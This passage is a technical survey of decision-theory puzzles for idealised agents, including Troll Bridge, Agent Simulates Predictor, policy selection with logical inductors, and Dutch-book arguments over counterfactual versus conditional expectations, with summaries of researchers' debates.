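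So the agent never strictly prefers a rewrite. It doesn't need to know which action its other self will take or to prove that its own logic is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption in line 3 is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, which need something like the reflection principle to avoid paradox. Christiano and colleagues' system for this isn't computationally feasible. A more realistic version would use logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for a theory that relies on what the agent would have committed to earlier.

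The theorem also gives an agent in a Löbian trap less help than its subject might suggest, because it takes the agent's conditional expectations as given, and in *Troll Bridge* those expectations are wrong. Suppose the agent is certain that crossing gives −10. Under the fairness assumption, rewriting its other self to cross is worth no more than crossing, so the agent sees no reason to do it, and its mistake tiles along with the rest of its design. If the agent instead realizes that the troll cares why it crosses, the fairness assumption fails, because two agents that both cross can get different payoffs.

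*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, tries to weaken the assumption in line 3. If the agent misjudges the best pair by at most ε, the error passes through the remaining steps without growing, so the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. The note then uses the auction agents from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* to argue that the average error shrinks to zero with experience, provided the agent's estimates track its actual rewards.

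Lines 4 and 5 also assume a great deal of knowledge, which the note identifies as a further difficulty. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 if the agent's other self chooses well and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while another action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better in either case. But if the agent expects its other self to choose badly when the agent takes the first action and well when the agent takes the second, it values the actions at 0.2 and 0.8 and takes the second. The note's main theorem therefore assumes that the agent's choice gives no evidence about what its other self will do. Without that assumption, the note's guarantee of the best outcome requires the agent to explore.

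## Choosing a policy before reasoning further

The remedies so far change what an agent does with a proof once it has found one. An agent could instead decide how to use its conclusions before it has reasoned far enough to reach the harmful ones. Deducing more can also lower an agent's payoff in a variant of Newcomb's problem, so the case for deciding early doesn't depend on trolls.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

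In Newcomb's problem, the predictor that decides whether to put $1,000,000 in the second box is usually much more powerful than the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant due to Gary Drescher, the predictor is weaker and can't simulate the agent in detail, but it has a good general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough computing power to work out exactly what the predictor will do.

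The agent therefore knows what the second box contains before it chooses. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent were too weak to calculate the prediction, it could treat its choice as evidence of the prediction, take one box and get $1 million.

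*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, can prove that PA is sound. Suppose the agent runs the best-first search over all proofs in PA, testing payoffs from $1,001,000 down to $0. The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box.

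1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can verify its result step by step. PA therefore proves whether the second box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both gives $1,000 and proves nothing better for either action. The agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all this quickly because it can prove that PA is sound. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

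The result changes if the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length and the predictor uses PA without one. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can then prove that taking one box gives $1,000,000, so it takes one box. It can't run the predictor's search itself, so it knows only that the prediction will match its choice.

A commenter on the post suggested that the PA agent might be right to take both boxes, since it can't know that the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing". Unlike the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, this proof relies on a correct calculation of what is in the box. The agent's mistake is to treat the contents as fixed, even though the predictor set them by working out what the agent would choose.

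The same thing can happen in bargaining. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a person and a powerful predictor each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars if the total is at most 10. The person writes 9, reasoning that the predictor will foresee this and settle for 1. The predictor does, so the better predictor gets less money.

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* addresses the objection that these problems might be unfair because the outcome seems to depend on how much computing power the agent uses as well as on what it does. It describes a long series of such problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor. The inductor would eventually learn any policy the agent consistently followed, whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy would matter.

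### Two states of one market

Demski proposed policy selection in 2017 so that an agent could benefit from a long calculation without letting every result change its choice. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy, a program that takes later prices as input and returns an action. A function f sets how early the agent chooses, and Demski gives log n as an example for the nth problem.

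```
A(n):
    m := f(n)
    run the market to day m
    if exploring:   policy := a random policy from the list
    otherwise:      policy := the policy with the highest
                              expected utility at day-m prices
    run the market on to day n
    return policy(day-n prices)
```

For the millionth problem, log n is about 14. The agent chooses a policy using the market prices of day 14, and the policy can then use the prices of day 1,000,000. One policy on the list might be "take the action that now has the highest expected utility", which makes the action depend entirely on the later prices. Another might be "take one box whatever the prices are".

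The day-14 market might not yet trade sentences about the millionth problem, because they are too long. It therefore estimates how each policy would do on an unspecified problem whose policy is chosen on day 14. The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but slowly, because with many new policies on the list, the one with the highest estimate may be the most overestimated one. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit from such errors by betting against all the policies near the top, which corrects the prices.

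Updateless decision theory similarly handles uncertainty about the outside world by choosing the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. Doing this for logical facts is harder because a prior that respects logic gives every theorem probability one from the start, so there is no earlier state in which the agent was unsure of a digit of π. A logical inductor can be unsure of the digit, but Garrabrant pointed out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that it has no prior to go back to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to supply one with a related design, which failed because it did not distinguish uncertainty about which logical theory is true from uncertainty about the results of computations. Policy selection uses the market's earlier prices in place of a prior.

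### What the early choice repairs

In the market version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs its own market for g(n) days, where g(n) is less than n. It then puts money in the second box in proportion to its probability that the agent will take one box. Suppose g(n) is 1,000 for the millionth problem. An agent that compares expected utilities on day 1,000,000 already knows how much is in the second box, so it takes both boxes.

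With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy on day 14, before the market can calculate the prediction. The predictor has time to repeat those 14 days and see which policy wins, so the amount in the box depends on the policy. Always taking one box therefore has the highest expected utility. By day 1,000,000 the agent's market shows that the box is full and that taking both would pay $1,000 more, but the agent still follows its policy and takes one. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever the probability that the agent takes one box is at least 95%, the best policy takes both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time, which earns almost $50 more on average than always taking one.

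This works only if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). If the agent chose its policy on day 2,000, the market could already have calculated the prediction, and the original loss would return.

Choosing early also helps when an agent would be better off acting as if it did not know some fact. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives an example. A being that can predict the agent's behavior looks up the trillionth digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 in the even case. Before anyone has calculated the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying looks like a loss of $100. An agent that uses policy selection will pay as long as the digit is too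 hard for the early market to calculate.

Garrabrant considers this kind of situation common, and gives poker and keeping secrets as examples. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, even if it makes a bad impression, so that refusing would not give them away if they did have a secret.

### The bridge again

Choosing a policy early does not get the agent past a troll that punishes exploration. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a slow enough f keeps the prediction from affecting the market that chooses the policy, but Demski argues that any f that keeps growing will eventually let the Löbian proof affect that market. If prices follow proofs as closely as the argument against ordinary logical inductors requires, the agent then chooses policies that stay off the bridge.

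Each new prediction takes longer to calculate than the last, so f(n) can always be too early a day for the market to have calculated the nth prediction. The Löbian proof, however, covers all large n at once, so the market only has to find it once. Suppose the market first takes the proof into account on day 100. With f(n) = log n, the agent does not use day-100 prices to choose a policy until about problem 3 × 10⁴³. It might cross safely until then, but it would have to choose its policy for all those problems using a market less than 100 days old. Fixing f at 99 would keep out the proof, along with everything else the market learned later.

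### No principled moment to choose

A designer who uses policy selection has to choose f, and the theory gives no guidance on how. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" for this reason, though he also thinks it solves more problems at once than any other trick he knows of. A slower f better protects the agent from harmful information, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies, because the market's prices on an early day such as day 14 could still be almost anything.

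Even at its earliest moment, an agent sometimes already knows too much to choose the best policy. Demski describes an agent whose creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but never existing would be worse, so planting is the best policy for an agent that doesn't yet know whether it exists. If its axioms or sense data already imply that it exists, it has no reason to plant, so the creator never runs it.

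An obvious improvement is to add a policy of waiting to the list, so that an inexperienced early market could choose to think for longer. Demski's follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), objects that this works only if the early beliefs are right about how unreliable they are, which nothing guarantees. Ideally they would already allow for everything that later calculations might show, so that the chosen policy would respond well to each result, but nobody has found beliefs like this.

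Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested adding another level, with a market at day f(f(n)) deciding how to use the market at day f(n). For the millionth problem, a market about three days old would make that decision. Soto replied that more levels give more protection but leave the first decision to a market with even worse beliefs. Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide immediately how to handle them. Demski answered that the market's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognize them.

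Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because the learning that makes an early market less chaotic eventually makes it vulnerable. Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the harmful ones can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen its policy in advance. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything, since it can respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self must still choose which facts its actions will depend on and may choose badly.

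Another commenter proposed being updateless about observations but not about computations. This rule would be clear and would never discourage the agent from thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would refuse to pay the $100 when the request depended on a digit of π. It would also take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, because it learns the prediction by computing it.

Choosing a policy early becomes dangerous when several agents do it. In the game of chicken, a driver who commits to going straight before learning anything about the other driver can force the other to swerve, but if both do this, they crash. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes the contest between two such agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

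### Stopping or forgetting

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed a more direct restraint. A person at the bridge could think, "I'm generally reasonable, so I'll probably be fine", and cross without thinking further. An agent could do the same if it could choose to stop thinking about a problem and regularly considered doing so. The Löbian argument might then fail, because an agent that had avoided the proof could be crossing for a reason it considered sensible.

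Demski asked what would make the agent stop, since thinking more is usually a good idea. If it stops because it has seen the Löbian proof, it has stopped too late. The proof is also short, so the agent may find it before first considering whether to stop. But stopping much earlier means relying on beliefs that have not had time to become reasonable. The agent "has no device for correction" if it wrongly decides that a line of thought is harmful, because it never follows that line far enough to discover the mistake.

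The commenter then suggested letting the agent reason first and, if it met a harmful proof, restore its earlier beliefs, forbid that line of reasoning and explore a different one. An agent that did this for every unwelcome conclusion would ignore all bad news and become deluded. The commenter therefore proposed that the agent use its ordinary decision procedure to choose a rule for when to roll back, and expected it to reject any rule that led to such self-deception.

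Demski replied that an agent restored to exactly its earlier state would find the proof again. The restored state therefore has to contain some trace of what happened, such as the mark on the forbidden line, and the agent might infer from it what it was supposed to forget. A rule for rolling back that used only what the agent knew beforehand would avoid this, but it would amount to deciding when to stop thinking.

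Even perfect forgetting can fail. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one particular action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realizes that the being does this. An agent that realizes it and then forgets acts as if it had never known, and is punished. Policy selection can do better because its agent keeps what it has learned. If the early market chose the policy "if the later prices show that someone rewards an action, take that action", the agent would collect the reward. But the market would have to value that policy correctly by day 14.

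## The objection that stricter logic makes decisions worse

Stopping early, forgetting and capping bets all keep an agent from acting on something it could prove. Demski has a general objection to such remedies. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he accepts that an agent which reasons "with some looseness" may get across the troll's bridge. What worries him is that anyone who improved its beliefs would make it stop crossing:

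1. An agent that gives a proved sentence a probability below one loses money to anyone who holds the proof.
2. Principles of good belief therefore favor closing the gap, and none of them favors leaving it open.
3. Closing the gap restores the Löbian proof that crossing is bad, so the agent stays off the bridge.
4. Looseness is therefore an exception to the agent's own standards, and nothing justifies the exception.

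Demski compares this to telling the agent to "hang loose in this one case, would you?" *Passing Troll Bridge* gives some support to the third premise. In its example, a market whose prices jump to $1 on proof probably refuses to cross the bridge, while the capped market can cross.

### What the gap costs

Suppose a safe crossing is worth $10, an unsafe one −$10, and staying $0. An agent that treats every theorem as 98% likely will accept 98 cents for a share that is certain to pay $1, and so lose 2 cents. A fully strict agent gives up the $10 crossing, which equals the loose agent's loss on 500 such shares. Demski grants that looseness doesn't lose much, but calls the loss a dead weight.

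A loose agent also needs a limit on bets, such as the cap, to keep the loss small. Without one, someone with a proof could buy a million shares and take $20,000 from it.

The agent may still not cross when B costs 98 cents. At that price, it gives "I cross and the bridge holds" a probability of 2%. If it thinks it has a 3% chance of crossing, it gives the bridge a two-thirds chance of holding if it crosses. It expects about 3.3 from crossing, so it crosses. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of crossing, it gives the bridge only a 4% chance of holding if it crosses, so it expects −9.2 and stays. In general, if p is the probability the agent gives to crossing, it crosses despite the proof only when B costs less than 1 − p/2 dollars.

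| Probability of crossing | B must cost less than | Loss per share at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.98 | $0.02 |
| 20% | $0.90 | $0.10 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| 99% | $0.505 | $0.495 |

An agent that expects to cross nearly every time must be ready to sell a theorem for about half its value. It never has to do this with B, because PA can't prove B if the agent would cross anyway. But if the agent treats all theorems alike, it loses value on the others. A designer could avoid that by loosening only the agent's belief in B, but this is the kind of special exception that Demski objects to.

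### Whether the loss is a fault

The first premise assumes that a rational agent never accepts a Dutch book. Versions of this idea differ in which truths the agent must be certain of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a weak version, in which only the truths of propositional logic (such as "it is raining or it is not") must have probability one. Stronger versions extend this to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. B is not a truth of propositional logic, so the weak version permits some doubt about it.

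Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent if and only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. Selling B for 98 cents doesn't by itself make an agent incoherent under this definition, because B is false under some interpretations of symbols such as "+". But the agent is also certain of PA's axioms. Suppose it pays $1 for a share that pays $1 if the axioms used in the proof are true, and sells a share of B for 98 cents. Any interpretation that makes those axioms true also makes B true. The agent therefore loses 2 cents if the axioms and B are all true, 2 cents if B is false, and $1.02 if B is true but the axioms are not all true. Because it loses under every interpretation, it is incoherent by Mahtani's definition too.

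This complaint is fair only if the agent itself has the proof, since an agent can be loose because it has not found the proof yet. Demski accepts that a bookmaker who knows every logical fact could take money from any computable reasoner, but doesn't count that as a Dutch book.

### How loose a limited reasoner is

Ordinary ignorance might get an agent across the bridge for a while, since every real reasoner is ignorant of most theorems. But the agent becomes stricter as it gets more time or a faster computer, and *Troll Bridge* already showed that an agent can fail just by respecting the proofs it finds.

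Critch's theorem about limited searches implies that a search can find Löbian proofs once its length limit is high enough, but it doesn't give that limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P". An explicit polynomial bound would show how long a search would be enough. As a first step, the paper suggests programming a limited proof search for two given agents and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

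Critch assumed that a system can verify a proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the theorem still holds if the second proof's length is only polynomial in ℓ, and uses this to prove that two copies of a program like FairBot cooperate above some search limit. The weaker assumption makes it harder to dismiss the trap as a product of unusually efficient proof systems, but the result doesn't establish how much searching a designer can safely allow.

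Some readers doubted that strict logic describes any real agent, since people's beliefs are full of contradictions and a single contradiction lets formal logic prove anything. Demski answered that a strict agent's axioms can be consistent even when the probabilities they describe are not. For example, a proof-based agent could act on what it can prove about the prices in a logical inductor's market.

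Another reader wanted to loosen the rules of logic themselves, because they thought the proof about the bridge went wrong by supposing something that contradicts PA's consistency. They argued that the same method would show that crossing implies 1 = 2. Demski disagreed. If PA proves "if I cross, then 1 = 2" and the agent crosses, it follows only that PA proves 1 = 2, whereas Löb's theorem needs the further conclusion that 1 = 2 is true. In the bridge problem, the troll supplies the missing step by blowing up the bridge if PA proves a contradiction. Demski added that a ban on contrary suppositions would also block ordinary arguments, such as the proof that A implies "not not A", which supposes A and then supposes its opposite.

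### Kosoy's question

The sharpest challenge to the objection came from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of their environment. Demski had written that an agent must respect logic to solve Troll Bridge in a meaningful way, and that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect it. Kosoy asked for a specific toy problem in which such an agent would fail for this reason.

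Demski said that he wouldn't call an agent defective for failing to respect logic, and that he didn't think he could produce a decision problem on which such an agent would do badly. He found it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and other reinforcement learners handle the bridge well, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that fails there.

His remaining reason for studying strict agents was that they are more revealing. A very capable learner probably does something like logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm has no explicit logic, and we would want to know how that reasoning gets past the Löbian proof. Demski later gave the example of a version of logical induction without built-in logic. It seems to have no trouble with the bridge, but it would become vulnerable if it came to believe strongly in something like PA, so an agent may become strict even if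 nobody programmed it to be.

Kosoy also questioned the first premise, asking why an agent should care that traders could exploit it if nobody in its environment can make those trades. For Kosoy, standards of belief matter only to the extent that they help an agent achieve its goals. Demski conceded that this was a weakness of Dutch book arguments. His main defense was that they keep leading to principles that seem attractive for other reasons, and he said he would welcome a formal link to practical success.

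If we judge agents by payoffs alone, looser logic is better at the bridge. Stricter logic lowers the agent's payoff by 10, while looser logic doesn't lower it, because no one there is selling bets on theorems. The auction agent also does well by this standard, without having orderly beliefs.

But a fixed amount of doubt can also lower an agent's payoff when there is no bookmaker. Suppose an agent has a correct proof that a second bridge, with no troll, will hold. Crossing safely has a payoff of 10, and a collapse has a payoff of −1,000. An agent that trusts proofs only 98% expects 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 from crossing, so it stays and misses the 10 it could have had. This doesn't answer Kosoy's question, because a learner that never uses proofs might cross on the strength of its experience. But a designer who deliberately adds doubt to a logical agent can't justify it by claiming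 that doubt improves payoffs in general, since it helps at the troll bridge and lowers the payoff at this one. The designer would need to know which kind of bridge the agent faces.

Demski and Kosoy also discussed what an agent might gain from logical reasoning. Demski's example was the goal in the procrastination paradox, which is that somebody eventually presses a button. A logical inductor can form reasonable expectations about such a goal, and Demski sketched an argument that an agent using one would press the button. To wait forever, the agent would always have to consider an eventual press at least as likely if it waits as if it presses now. The probability of a press given "I press now" approaches one, but if nobody ever presses the button, the inductor should keep some lasting probability that nobody will. Kosoy was skeptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future and wanted a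 rigorous theorem.

### Strict beliefs and freer choices

Demski wants to keep the agent's beliefs strict and loosen the step from belief to action. The agent would give probability one to every theorem, including theorems about its own actions, but the figure it uses to choose an action would not have to follow from those beliefs in the usual way.

This figure is the agent's counterfactual expectation for the action. Evidential decision theory sets it equal to the conditional expectation. Demski uses "causal decision theory" for any theory that may calculate it differently.

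For a long time he resisted Eisenstat's view that Troll Bridge supports such theories, because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals were. He came to see that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to. Probability theory leaves people free to choose their starting beliefs, subject to a few coherence conditions, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Counterfactuals might also allow wide freedom within a few constraints.

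Demski calls the most liberal theory of this kind permissive counterfactual decision theory. It adds to the agent's language a basic expression C(A|B), meaning that A would be the case if B were, with one main axiom:

```
C(A|B)  and  B   →   A
```

If the agent says that crossing would lead to safety and then crosses, the crossing must be safe. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. Any further axioms in the theory must be weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The theory has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation, which sometimes means trying an action to learn from it.

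Under this theory, a proof that crossing is bad doesn't necessarily stop the agent from crossing. But the theory also lets an agent be certain that an action leads to one result while choosing as if it led to another. Demski thinks this is too permissive and gives a betting argument against it.

### A Dutch book against unequal expectations

Demski set out a careful version of the argument in 2020. Suppose an agent has a counterfactual expectation of 10 for some action and a conditional expectation of 4, and thinks there is a 50% chance it will take the action. A bookmaker offers a contract that pays the agent 10 − U if it takes the action, where U is the utility the action brings. If U is above 10, the agent pays the bookmaker the difference. If the agent does something else, the contract is void.

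1. Before the agent decides, it values the contract by its ordinary beliefs. If it takes the action, it expects a payment of 10 − 4 = 6. With a 50% chance of taking the action, the contract is worth 3.
2. The bookmaker asks for 2, and the agent buys.
3. As the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 1.
4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it considers taking the action, it expects U to be 10, so the contract is worth 10 − 10 = 0.
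5. If it considers any other action, the contract is void and is also worth 0.
6. So the agent sells, whatever else it does. It has paid 2 and received 1, and ends with nothing to show for the loss.

If the conditional expectation is the higher one, the same method works with the payment reversed. The bookmaker can do this without predicting the agent's choice, because he needs to know only the two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent knows too.

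Demski argues that the agent learned nothing between the two offers, so its reversal can't be defended as a change of mind. Even if considering an action counted as learning something, the agent sells back in every case, so it should never have bought.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about causal decision theory in its usual sense. It describes a single choice in which following the theory's advice loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book with bets at two times. Eisenstat, who had favored a theory like the permissive one, came to accept Demski's argument.

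The argument applies only if the agent gives the action a positive probability, because otherwise the contract is worthless from the start. The possible loss also shrinks as that probability falls. At 1% instead of 50%, the same contract would be worth only 6 cents, so an agent can tolerate larger disagreements about actions it rarely takes.

One critic pointed out that forced exploration may be the only source of the positive probability. The agent could then reasonably sell the contract in the cases where its own choice takes effect, because the contract's value comes from the cases where exploration overrides that choice. Demski replied that a decision theory should advise agents of all kinds, and that this one would still advise an exploring agent to sell at a loss. He also granted that a small bet on one's own action might influence the action, and that ruling this out is an assumption.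 Mahtani's test gives another reason for caution, because the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails it, and that argument also relies on bets at different times. Reflection is the principle that present beliefs should agree with expected future beliefs.

Demski reports a more basic doubt from Garrabrant, who thinks that probabilities are suited to things the agent can't affect, and that reasoning about the consequences of one's actions needs a different concept. Demski calls this position sensible, but answers that probabilities, suitably generalized, seem able to handle this reasoning without giving up so many assumptions.

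### Equal in fact but not in a supposition

Demski argues that the two expectations must agree in the real world but may differ inside a supposition. On this view, the agent doesn't have to use conditional expectations, which lead it to refuse the bridge. The two expectations can agree without the agent calculating one from the other.

His simplest example is an agent that starts with a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and conditional expectations to match. The Löbian argument begins as before:

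1. Suppose PA proves B, that crossing gives −10. The agent gives B probability one.
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is therefore −10.
3. So the agent won't cross for the sake of expected utility, and would cross only for a bad reason.

The third line now fails. The agent chooses by its counterfactual expectation, which is still 10 for crossing and looks best, so it crosses. The troll has no reason to blow up the bridge, and the agent gets 10. PA can't prove that a proof of B would make B true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

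The failed argument doesn't prove B, so the conditional expectation for crossing can also stay at 10. The two expectations would have differed only if B had been provable. A bookmaker can't profit from this, because he can't place bets inside a supposition.

This gives Demski a partial answer to his own objection. An agent with a loose belief loses 2 cents on every share that somebody buys, so it always has a reason to tighten the belief. It has no such reason to close a gap that opens only inside a false supposition, because it loses no money by leaving the gap open. Demski remarks that one could see his proposal as a more principled reason for letting the relationship with logic be loose.

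Some pressure to tighten remains, though. An agent that learns its counterfactuals from experience will get some wrong at first, and a bookmaker can exploit those errors. Demski was tempted to build agreement between the two expectations into the agent's initial beliefs, since good evidence would bring them together anyway. But he noted that this might make the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge again.

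### Objections to the proposal

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader objected that such an agent must be willing to ignore a proof. It would believe that crossing gives −10 and still cross as if it gave 10. An agent that can ignore conclusive evidence here might do the same in other decisions.

Demski agreed that this was "precisely the sacrifice I'm making", but argued that every solution must make it in some form, because the Löbian argument applies whenever an agent's expectations for its actions follow from whatever it proves. He also denied that the counterfactual would be false about the world. The agent must correct it whenever it takes the action and sees a different result, so a long record of safe crossings can support it. And because the proof of B never appears, the agent never has to ignore it. This is a good answer for B, but it doesn't resolve the reader's second worry,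 because an agent that is free to depart from its proofs needs some other reason to follow the useful ones.

The same reader tried to rebuild the trap with a troll that punishes any agent whose counterfactuals don't match reality. The reader supposed that PA proves B and the agent crosses. The agent's expectation of 10 would then conflict with B and so be mistaken, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Demski pointed out that the reader had supposed only that PA proves B, not that B is true, so nothing yet showed that the expectation of 10 was mistaken. The reader had assumed the argument's conclusion in order to reach it, and withdrew the step.

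A troll could avoid the gap by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses with a counterfactual expectation that differs from its conditional one. Demski answers that this troll punishes everyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory, whose followers don't cross either. It would then be obvious that nobody should cross, so the agent would no longer be missing an opportunity. That seems right as a standard for fair problems, but it depends on treating "crossing looks best" as a good reason even when the agent has proved otherwise, which a supporter of evidential decision theory would dispute.

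A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* raised a harder problem. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactuals from a system of reasoning, X, that draws conclusions much as PA does. A new troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and the original proof would work with X in place of PA. Separating X from the agent's beliefs doesn't help, because X's conclusions still determine what the agent does. The agent can escape only if X lacks some rule that PA has. But if somebody could identify the faulty rule, the agent could reason without it from the start and wouldn't need two systems.

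Demski answers by making X very weak, with so few rules that the proof cannot begin. He suspects that the mistake is moving from "it is not the case that I cross safely" to "if I crossed, I would not be safe". The first statement is true of anyone who doesn't cross, even if crossing would be safe. But he agrees that the concern is serious, since a weak system might gradually learn to behave like a strong one.

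### Bad starting beliefs

The commenter was also unimpressed by the agent that starts out expecting 10 from crossing, because choosing the right starting belief looks like writing the answer into the agent. Another agent could start out expecting −10. It would never cross on purpose, and its belief would be correct if the bridge would explode when the agent crossed for any other reason.

Demski conceded that his agent could fail again if it started with the wrong beliefs, or if wealth was wrongly distributed among an inductor's traders. He aims to make crossing a rational option, not to show that every refusal is irrational. By his first test of a genuine Troll Bridge problem, a failure that depends on starting beliefs is less serious than one that no starting belief can prevent.

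He also expects learning to help. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing stay far apart, it has a reason to cross and find out which is right. An agent that cares enough about the future and doesn't fear traps should therefore keep testing until the two agree. This is a conjecture, and an agent that does fear traps might never run the test.

### The missing constraints

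Demski calls the theory he wants restrictive counterfactual decision theory. It would constrain the permissive theory enough that learned counterfactuals approach learned conditional expectations, at least where the agent gets good feedback, but not so much that a proof of B lowers the counterfactual expectation for crossing. Nobody has found axioms that meet both requirements.

A version of Newcomb's problem illustrates why an agent using the permissive theory may never learn. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. Under the hypothesis Demski calls physical, the agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the big box. If p is the probability that the agent takes only the big box, this hypothesis values that choice at 10p and taking both boxes at 1 + 10p. A logical hypothesis values them at 10 and 1, which is correct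 whichever the agent chooses.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the physical hypothesis dominates the market, so a contract on the payoff from taking one box costs $5 and a contract on the payoff from taking both costs $6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a one-box contract and sells a two-box contract. If the agent takes one box, it gets $10, and the one-box contract rises to $10. But this payoff shows that the big box was full. Under the physical hypothesis, taking both boxes would therefore have paid $11, so the two-box contract rises to $11. The agent never took both boxes, so no observation can correct that price.

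| Agent takes | Gain on one-box contract | Gain on two-box contract | Total | Total if void bets are refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $5 | −$5 | $0 | $5 |
| Both boxes | −$5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |

The trader with the correct hypothesis breaks even and never gains influence. A commenter suggested that the price for the untaken action might not change, in which case this trader would profit. Demski said that he had looked for a profitable strategy and hadn't found one, but would be glad to be wrong. Eisenstat once defended the physical hypothesis as reasonable for an agent that believes the predictor rewards one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment. A human supervisor could supply some of the missing feedback by correcting the agent's most obviously wrong counterfactuals about actions it didn't take.

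As the last column shows, refunds would fix the problem, because only the contract on the action taken would count. But ordinary conditional bets make the bridge problem return. A trader normally builds a bet on "safe, if I cross" from a bet on "I cross and it is safe" and a hedge that pays if the agent stays. Once PA proves B, the first bet is worthless, and the conditional probability of safety falls to zero.

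Demski suggests making the refunded bet a basic contract that traders can't take apart. Suppose a contract that pays $1 for a safe crossing costs 95 cents. A trader who sells it because of a proof of B gains nothing if the agent stays, loses 5 cents if the agent crosses safely, and gains 95 cents only if the bridge explodes. So a proof alone no longer earns the trader money. The agent would still need the chicken rule, because it learns nothing from a contract on an action it never takes. But it could also cross because the contracts favor crossing, so the Löbian argument couldn't show that it must have crossed for a bad reason.

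Refunds alone are not enough. The contracts in the capped market were also void when the agent stayed, and without the cap a trader with a proof could still crash their price. A working version must require the trader's budget to cover what it would lose if the agent crossed safely, even after PA has ruled out a safe crossing. Demski admitted that his suggestion "sounds like a huge hack". The suggestion also gives up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), in cases where it is well defined. Philosophers have mostly questioned the formula only where it would divide by zero.

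In 2021 Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled, provided the mathematics worked out. Readers later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics. One of them outlined a theory meant to cross the bridge and keep the two expectations consistent, but it was not fully formalized and had no account of learning. The 2025 work by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport on agents that trust their successors takes conditional expectations as given, so it does not supply the missing constraints. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* (2026) posted a literature survey made with the AI model Claude. It still lists Demski, Garrabrant and Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, as regarding the main problems as unsolved. The survey is weak evidence of their present views, because its quotations from Garrabrant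 and Dai date from 2017 and 2023.
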